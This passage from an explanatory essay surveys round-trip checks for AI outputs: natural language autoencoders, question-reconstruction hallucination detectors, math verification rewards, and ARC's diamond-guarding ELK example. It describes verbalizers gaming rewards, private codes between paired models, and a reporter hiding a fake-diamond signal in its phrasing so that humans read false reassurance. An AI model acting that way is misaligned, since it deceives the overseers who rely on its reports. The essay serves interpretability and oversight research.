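The tests also differ, so the released NLAs may be less free of codes than they appear. Paraphrasing would not have exposed the code in the stories, since changing "at the market" to "in a marketplace" keeps the false word's meaning. An independent inverse is a better test. The nearest equivalent for released NLAs is an experiment, also described by Denamganaï, in which Anurin passed explanations from one model's verbalizer to another model's reconstructor. The explanations remained usable, but the switch lost the equivalent of 20% to 60% of the improvement from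 reinforcement learning. Most of the information was therefore not private to one pair. The loss may come from differences between the two models, or partly from wording that only the original pair used in that way.

### Outside evidence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses and testing these by other methods. This avoids most of the problems above, because a false explanation then wastes some of an auditor's time but doesn't become a finding. It works less well if people treat the absence of a suspicious explanation as evidence that a model is safe, since an explanation may leave out something important because mentioning it does little to improve the reconstruction.

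Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for accepting an explanation as evidence.

- **Independence.** At least a sample of the claims about what a state does should face a test that could prove them wrong, such as changing the state and observing the model.
- **Reference.** Reports should separate the words that identify a state from those that say what it does, so readers can see which part the reconstruction score supports.
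- **Stakes.** The standard of evidence should rise with the cost of a mistake. Reports should also give the error rate for claims that someone can check, as a minimum estimate for claims that nobody can.

An auditor can check the first condition in practice by editing the claim and using the edit to change the model's activation, as in the rabbit and reward experiments. If the edit doesn't affect the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the auditor can see whether the model's behaviour changes as it should if the claim is true. The third condition is less certain. A verbalizer may be wrong less often about a model's reasoning than about the names in a text, so its error rate for names isn't necessarily a minimum for its error rate for reasoning.

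### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for accuracy. Their NLA explains activations from Qwen3-8B. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the text up to the chosen token and four possible continuations, then gives each explanation a score s from 1 to 9. The new reward is

r + β(s − 5)/4,

where r is the usual reconstruction reward. An explanation with a middling score of 5 is unaffected, and the best and worst explanations gain or lose β. Bazzani and Mossing set β so that the judge accounted for about half of the variation in the total reward.

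At first they used this reward throughout training. False claims became less common, but mainly because the explanations became vague. For a notice about a Korean-language event, the standard NLA's explanation included made-up connections to the University of California, Berkeley and Loyola University Chicago. The explanation from the NLA with the accuracy reward was more accurate but less informative, describing an "academic event or presentation announcement" at what was probably a university.

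Using the reward only for the last 50 of 550 training steps worked better. Claims about the text became much more accurate, and the judge's vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The explanations became somewhat worse at mentioning concepts that the researchers had inserted into the model's activations, but there was no meaningful decline on the other tests.

The accuracy reward doesn't cover the claims that Šekrst and Geld worry about. The judge's instructions are to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, because the judge can't check them. Training might make a verbalizer more careful in general, but it might also make unfounded claims about the model's thoughts more convincing by pairing them with accurate summaries of the text.

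### Reading more than one layer

Some errors may arise because the verbalizer receives too little information. Bazzani and Mossing therefore gave it activations from 28 layers at the same token. The reconstructor still had to recover only one of them. The verbalizer became better at revealing secret words that some versions of Qwen had learned to conceal, and at detecting concepts inserted at an early layer. On the other tests, it did about as well as the standard version or better.

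A further addition combined information from earlier tokens, which helped the explanations indicate when a book passage was written. Together with the short accuracy phase, these changes improved most test scores.

When the verbalizer received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens separately, its explanations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. This copying tells an auditor nothing new, but it could account for much of this NLA's FVE of about 0.8, since a reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text reached 0.64.

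NLA explanations can still contain true information that a model doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to estimate the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the questions, Qwen was more accurate when it read the standard NLA's explanations than when it read the text. But the advantage depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, which leaves less for an NLA to add.

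### When better reconstruction means worse explanations

Every test score in Bazzani and Mossing's study improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, some kept improving, including the score on the test of secret words, while others levelled off. Two scores fell even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. One measured whether an explanation mentioned a plausible method for solving a maths problem, and the other came from the test of when a book was written.

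Bazzani and Mossing suggest that explanations have limited space, and training gradually fills it with whatever helps reconstruction most. The method used to solve a problem may be very useful to an auditor but have little effect on the activation. Developers therefore can't use the FVE alone to decide when to stop training. They need separate tests for the kinds of information they care about, and may have to accept a lower FVE.

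### Training against false alternatives

Denamganaï proposes a contrastive reward, which would train an NLA to distinguish a true account from false ones. A common form of the loss is

max(0, γ − s(true) + s(best rival)),

where s measures how well an account fits the explanation and γ is the required margin. Suppose γ is 0.10, the true account scores 0.80 and the best false one 0.79. The loss is then 0.09, and it reaches zero only when the true account leads by at least 0.10. A small but important difference, such as trademark or copyright, would now affect the reward even if it hardly affected the reconstruction.

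Nobody has yet trained an NLA this way. The false accounts would have to be convincing, because an NLA can already distinguish completely different conversations. Developers would also need to know which account is true. They can know this for claims about a text, but for claims about a model's intentions they would first have to create a model whose intentions they knew.

Directly rewarding grounded claims is not a good substitute. Dingeto tried this with rejection sampling and GRPO. The reward rose, but an independent audit found no increase in the share of grounded claims. The verbalizer had learned to combine and rearrange its sentences in ways that raised the reward.

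### Changing the model under study

Dingeto's own solution is to train the target model so that important information is easier to read. The method, RECAP, attaches simple linear classifiers to one of the model's layers during training. They predict chosen facts about the text, and the model trains to reduce

language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss,

where w is the weight on the second part. This encourages the model to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. Dingeto then discards the classifiers and trains new probes to check the result, because the original classifiers might have developed a private code with the model.

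In the artificial stories, new NLAs trained on the modified models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time. No private codes developed in any of the five runs, and the models' language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats.

The results for Pythia-160M were weaker. The chosen facts were whether each of 64 common words had appeared recently. With RECAP, 44% of the words that the NLA reported had really appeared, compared with 6% without it. New probes read the same activations much more accurately than the NLA did. They were also useful for checking its claims. Given one true claim and one false one, a probe ranked the true one higher about 96% of the time with RECAP and 82% without it.

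This method requires access to the model's training, and its effect fades within a few hundred steps if later training leaves out the classifiers. It also covers only facts that developers choose in advance. Information that is easy to read may have little influence on what the model does, and Dingeto found that altering these activations barely changed the model's behaviour. As in Chalnev's experiments, the probe is the more reliable tool for questions known in advance.

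A probe also has the advantage of reading the activation directly, whereas someone who can edit an explanation could add a false claim that barely changes its reconstruction score.

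## Can a round trip check what a language model tells its users?

A round trip can often show that a language model ignored part of a request or answered a different question. It is much worse at showing that an answer is false, because a user's question seldom contains the facts needed to judge the answer. Researchers have mostly used such round trips to check finished answers. Using them to train models is newer and has worked for mathematics.

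### Guessing the question from the answer

In *InterrogateLLM*, Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024) tried to detect invented answers by asking models which question an answer belonged to. The original prompt contains a question, such as "What actors played in the 1995 movie Jumanji?", and a few other questions with their answers as examples.

1. The model answers with a list of actors.
2. The researchers reverse the examples, so that each answer comes before its question, and put the new list of actors at the end. One or more models then write the question that should follow. Each model does this five times, with a little more randomness each time.
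3. An embedding model turns the original question and the reconstructed questions into vectors and measures how similar they are.
4. If the average similarity is below 0.91, the method flags the answer as invented.

The tests covered film casts, book authors and dates, and capital cities. The answers came from GPT-3 and two sizes of Llama-2, early models that made up a lot. The smaller Llama-2 model gave a substantially wrong cast for 87% of the films. With all three models guessing the question from those answers, the method had a balanced accuracy of 81%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong answers flagged and the share of right answers passed. SelfCheckGPT, which asks the original question several more times and looks for disagreement, scored 63%. On GPT-3's film casts, the method scored 74% and SelfCheckGPT 68%. SelfCheckGPT often failed because the model made the same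 mistake every time, whereas guessing the question at least tests the answer in a different way.

The method relies on facts the inverse model has learned about the world. If an answer lists an invented cast for a film, the names usually point to a different film or to none, so the inverse model reconstructs the wrong question. But some wrong answers still lead back to the right question. If a model answers "Sydney" when someone asks for the capital of Australia, the inverse model will probably still reconstruct the question correctly, even if it has learned that the capital is Canberra, because Sydney is in Australia. The answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" makes reconstruction even easier because it repeats most of the question.

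Yehuda and colleagues report similar failures. Sometimes a model invented an answer and then recovered the original question from it. A cast list with one extra actor also passed, because the other names were enough to identify the film. The method can also flag true answers, since one answer may fit many questions.

Code is even harder to turn back into a question. *CHORD* (2026) introduces another hallucination detector and compares it with InterrogateLLM. For programming and tool-using tasks, *CHORD* had the inverse model recover the user's goal instead of the wording of the request. This change is sensible, but a program's goal can be obvious even when the program contains a bug.

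### Looking for lost and invented conditions

A reader can infer much more about a problem from a worked solution than from the answer alone. *RCoT* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this to find places where a model has misread a maths problem. In one example, a meeting has moved to "11 am tomorrow, 10/16/1924", and the problem asks for the date one year before today. ChatGPT treated 16 October as today's date, so its answer was a day late.

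1. The model reads its own solution and writes out the problem that the solution seems to solve.
2. It splits the original problem and the reconstructed one into lists of separate conditions.
3. It checks whether each condition in either list follows from the other list, and whether the two problems ask for the same thing.
4. If it finds differences, it receives them as feedback and revises the solution.

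Unlike in most round-trip rewards, the comparison runs in both directions. A condition found only in the original problem was overlooked or changed, and one found only in the reconstruction was invented.

The method raised ChatGPT's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 79.0% to 82.0%. Gains across seven datasets ranged from 1.1 to 5.0 points. Splitting the problems into conditions was essential. When ChatGPT compared the two problems as whole texts, its GSM8K accuracy fell to 74.2%, lower than with no check. Just telling the model to double-check its work also lowered accuracy on AQuA, a harder dataset, from 51.3% to 42.7%, probably because the model abandoned correct answers.

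Xue and colleagues sorted 100 of ChatGPT's wrong answers by cause and counted how many causes the check had found.

| Cause | Wrong answers | Cause found |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a condition | 6 | 5 |
| Invented a condition | 31 | 16 |
| Misread the question | 8 | 5 |
| Other, such as arithmetic or logic | 55 | 0 |

The zero is expected. A model that sets up a problem correctly but multiplies wrongly has still written a solution to the right problem, so the reconstructed problem matches the original. Newer models should be better at comparing conditions, but that won't help when the conditions are the same.

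Finding the mistake was harder than correcting it. ChatGPT reached 94.6% on GSM8K when the researchers wrote the feedback themselves, but 86.3% when they told it only that its answer was wrong.

### Solving for a hidden number

A round trip does reveal arithmetic mistakes if the inverse step requires calculation. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called FOBAR, which hides a number in the problem and has the model work it out from a proposed answer.

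One of their problems gives the sum of three consecutive odd numbers as 69 and asks for the smallest. Out of 40 attempts, the model answered 23 in 24 of them and 21, the correct answer, in 16. A majority vote would therefore choose 23. FOBAR replaces 69 with x, supplies each proposed answer in turn, and asks for x. Given 21, the model found 69 in all ten attempts. Given 23, it found 75 every time. The method then scores each answer A by

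P(A) ∝ √( P_F(A) · P_B(A) ),

where P_F is the answer's share of the original votes and P_B is its share of the successful recoveries. For 21 this is √(0.4 × 1), or 0.63, and for 23 it is almost zero, so FOBAR chooses 21.

On six datasets, FOBAR beat majority voting by an average of 1.8 points for text-davinci-003 (from 83.2% to 85.0%), 1.0 for GPT-3.5-Turbo (86.0% to 87.0%) and 0.3 for GPT-4 (91.6% to 91.9%). The stronger models had less room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain the decline, because FOBAR removed about 11% of the errors left by majority voting for text-davinci-003 and under 4% for GPT-4.

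A check can also choose only among the answers it receives. Majority voting with GPT-3.5-Turbo got 505 problems wrong, and for 211 of them the model had not produced the right answer in any attempt. FOBAR reduced the other 294 errors to 240.

Many wrong answers pass the check. Models recovered the hidden number only about twice as often from right answers as from wrong ones. One reason may be that a misunderstanding, unlike a random slip, can easily affect both legs in ways that cancel out, especially when one model does both. In the example above, the wrong answer, 23, is the middle of the three numbers, so the model probably divided 69 by 3 and stopped there, although the problem asked for the smallest. If it had made the same mistake when working backward, it would have multiplied 23 by 3 and recovered 69.

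### Training on the hidden number

In August 2025, She and colleagues made nearly the same test the training reward in DuPO, so training needs no answer key.

Some hidden numbers can't be worked out from the answer. For example, if a problem asks whether 14 is even, the answer "yes" doesn't identify the 14. She and colleagues therefore used an automatic filter to keep only hidden numbers that the answer should determine uniquely. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved in four mathematics competitions.

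| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 30.2 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.9 | 74.4 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 77.1 | 84.4 |

The size of these gains is less certain than it looks. The paper describes the scores as averages over 32 attempts at each problem, but for these four models every competition score equals a whole number of problems out of 30 or 40, as it would if each model had tried each problem once. If the scores do come from single attempts, Qwen3-4B solved eight more problems out of 130. Still, all four models improved, which is unlikely to be luck.

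A comparison with ordinary training is more convincing. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems twice, once with DuPO's reward and once with a reward for matching the true answers. After 600 steps both versions solved about 35% of the test problems, so the hidden number apparently guided training almost as well as the true answers did. Without the filter, Qwen3-4B's gain on three of the competitions fell from 7.5 points to 2.1.

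DuPO's score can also select answers without any training. The model writes several solutions, tries to recover the hidden numbers from each final answer, and keeps the solution whose answer allows the most successful recoveries. This raised Qwen3-4B from 68.4% to 77.7% on two competitions. The gain is much larger than FOBAR's, but FOBAR's gain is over majority voting, while DuPO's is over the model's ordinary answers.

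Mathematics suits this reward unusually well. The hidden number and the answer determine each other, and a one-number answer leaves little room for a private code. The inverse model receives the final answer but not the reasoning, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation can't influence it. The models tested were also small, with at most eight billion parameters, so the results don't indicate how much a leading model would gain.

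### Recovering a request from the response

The same idea can be applied to ordinary requests by rewarding a response according to how well an inverse model can recover the prompt from it. Suppose a user asks for a vegetarian recipe that serves four and takes under half an hour. A chicken dish for two makes that prompt very hard to recover, so the reward discourages responses that ignore instructions. But it doesn't penalize a recipe that is listed as taking 25 minutes and actually takes 50. It also doesn't penalize an unsafe cooking temperature, because the prompt contains no information about safe temperatures.

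Restating the request is an even easier way to score well. A response could open with "Here is a quick vegetarian recipe for four" and then give a recipe for chicken stew. The inverse model might recover the prompt from the first sentence alone. Developers could remove such sentences before passing the response to the inverse model, much as *Cycle-Consistent Search* has to keep an agent from submitting the user's question as a search query.

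Instructions to leave something out cause the opposite problem. If the user asks for a recipe without peanuts, a good response has no peanuts, like most recipes, so the inverse model cannot infer from it that the user mentioned them. The reward would be higher for a response that adds a needless remark about peanuts.

Summaries are a better fit, because the facts are in the document being summarized. If a council rejected a plan and the model writes that it approved the plan, minutes reconstructed from the summary will contradict the original. But a good summary omits most of its source, so rewarding full recovery would encourage long, detailed summaries. A two-way comparison like the one in RCoT seems more suitable. Developers could list the main points a summary should keep, and separately check whether each of its claims follows from the document.

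### A check becomes weaker when it becomes a reward

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong, and a round-trip check fails 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones. The check's balanced accuracy is 72.5%, close to InterrogateLLM's result for GPT-3's answers about film casts. Out of 1,000 answers, 40 wrong ones and 765 right ones pass. An answer that passes therefore has a 5% chance of being wrong, half the original rate.

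The developers then train the model to pass the check. Suppose this training makes its answers no more accurate, but the check now fails only 10% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones.

| | Wrong answers that pass | Right answers that pass | Share of passing answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 765 | 5.0% |
| After training | 90 | 855 | 9.5% |

The share of answers that pass has risen from 80.5% to 94.5%, but a pass is now almost no evidence that an answer is correct, because 10% of all answers are wrong anyway. If the developers advertise the check as a safeguard, users are worse off than before.

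This can happen because training reinforces whatever passes. A model may learn to restate the question in its answer, or to make mistakes that the inverse also makes. Training may also reduce real errors, as it did in DuPO's experiments. In the example, the model's overall error rate would have to fall from 10% to about 5.2% for a passing answer to be as reliable as before.

The pass rate can't distinguish these outcomes. Developers need to measure the check's failure rates on a set of questions with known answers, and repeat the measurement after each round of training. They can also train on one check and keep a different one for evaluation. Using a check only to choose among finished answers puts less optimization pressure on it than training on it does, as the protein experiments suggested.

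### When nobody knows the right answer

A set of known answers doesn't help with questions that people can't answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), analyses this case. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond. A prediction model forecasts what a camera will show after each plan the system might carry out, and people choose the plans whose forecasts look good. Some plans let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake. The prediction model has to infer the swap to forecast the picture, but people looking at the picture see what appears to be the real diamond.

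ARC wants to train a "reporter" that reads the prediction model's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The training examples can include only situations that people understand. Two different reporters would do equally well on them: a direct translator, which reports what the prediction model has worked out, and a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, which is when the reporter matters most.

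A round trip seems to offer a way to favour the direct translator. *ELK contest submission route understanding through the human*, a prize-winning proposal in ARC's contest for solutions, trains a second model to make the predictions using only the reporter's answers. A human simulator answers "yes" both when the diamond is real and when a perfect fake has replaced it, so its answers leave out information that the second model could use. A direct translator's answers include that information, so it should earn a higher reward.

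The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* raises the objection that the reporter can pass on the information without telling people. It could convey a great deal by varying the phrasing and syntax of its answers while keeping their meaning the same. It might write "The diamond is in the room" when the diamond is real and "In the room is the diamond" when it is fake. The second model learns the difference and predicts well, but a person reads the same reassurance both times. The reporter can also give false answers to questions that nobody can check, using the pattern of yes and no as a code.

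Requiring short or predictable answers would make such a code harder to use, but one bit is enough to distinguish a real diamond from a fake. According to the discussion of the prize-winning proposal, simple penalties of this kind don't solve the general problem.

Christiano and colleagues make a broader argument about consistency checks that also applies to round trips. People could compare the reporter's answers about two nearly identical burglaries, where the camera shows the tampering in only one. A human simulator would report tampering only in that one, which would look suspicious. But a more capable reporter could learn to give consistent false answers. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some set of false answers would always pass, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to establish the truth. They also think such a set may be easy to find, because the answers only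 have to be consistent with what people understand, however complicated the prediction model is. They call this argument far from conclusive, and think some check might still make honest answers easier to produce than consistent false ones.

ARC rejects a proposal if it fails in any plausible case, so its argument doesn't estimate how likely the failure is. In experiments, a private code developed in a small artificial version of natural language autoencoders, but tests of the released autoencoders have found little sign of one. The worry is strongest when the two models train together for a long time and people can't test the answers independently.

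### Human and independent inverses

If people served as the inverse, a model would no longer be rewarded for writing in a code they can't read. For example, developers could show readers only the model's summary of a document, ask them questions about the document, and score the summary by how many they answer correctly. This would be too slow for GRPO but could work with preference optimization, as it did for the speech synthesizer.

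However, a human inverse only ensures that people can use the information in an output. A reader who sees "The capital of Australia is Sydney" can recover the question perfectly, even though the answer is false. In the diamond example, people can't supply a correct score for a theft they never discover. Human readers also fill in missing details from general knowledge, as capable models do.

An independent inverse takes fewer resources, and results from Yehuda and colleagues give some idea of how useful it is. The table shows their results on film casts, with three reconstructed questions per answer. It gives the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, which would be 50% with guessing.

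| Model that answered | Same model guesses three times | Three models guess once each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 78.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 82.5 | 84.0 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | 78.6 | 81.9 |

Using different models therefore helped a little, even with the same number of guesses, but replacing the original model with a weaker one did not. In the full method, with five guesses, the score for GPT-3's answers was 81.7 when GPT-3 guessed the questions and 75.1 when the smaller Llama-2 did; an inverse model can't recognize the cast of a film it doesn't know. None of these models had trained on the answers, so the experiment is evidence about shared mistakes, not private codes.

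Even an independent inverse model shares many misconceptions with the model it checks, because language models learn from much the same text. Looking up a factual claim in a reliable source is therefore a better test than asking another model to guess the question from the answer. An independent inverse is more promising for detecting dropped conditions and ignored instructions, because the prompt contains what the inverse has to recover.

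The inverse also has to remain independent, which it won't if developers repeatedly use its scores to choose between versions of a model.
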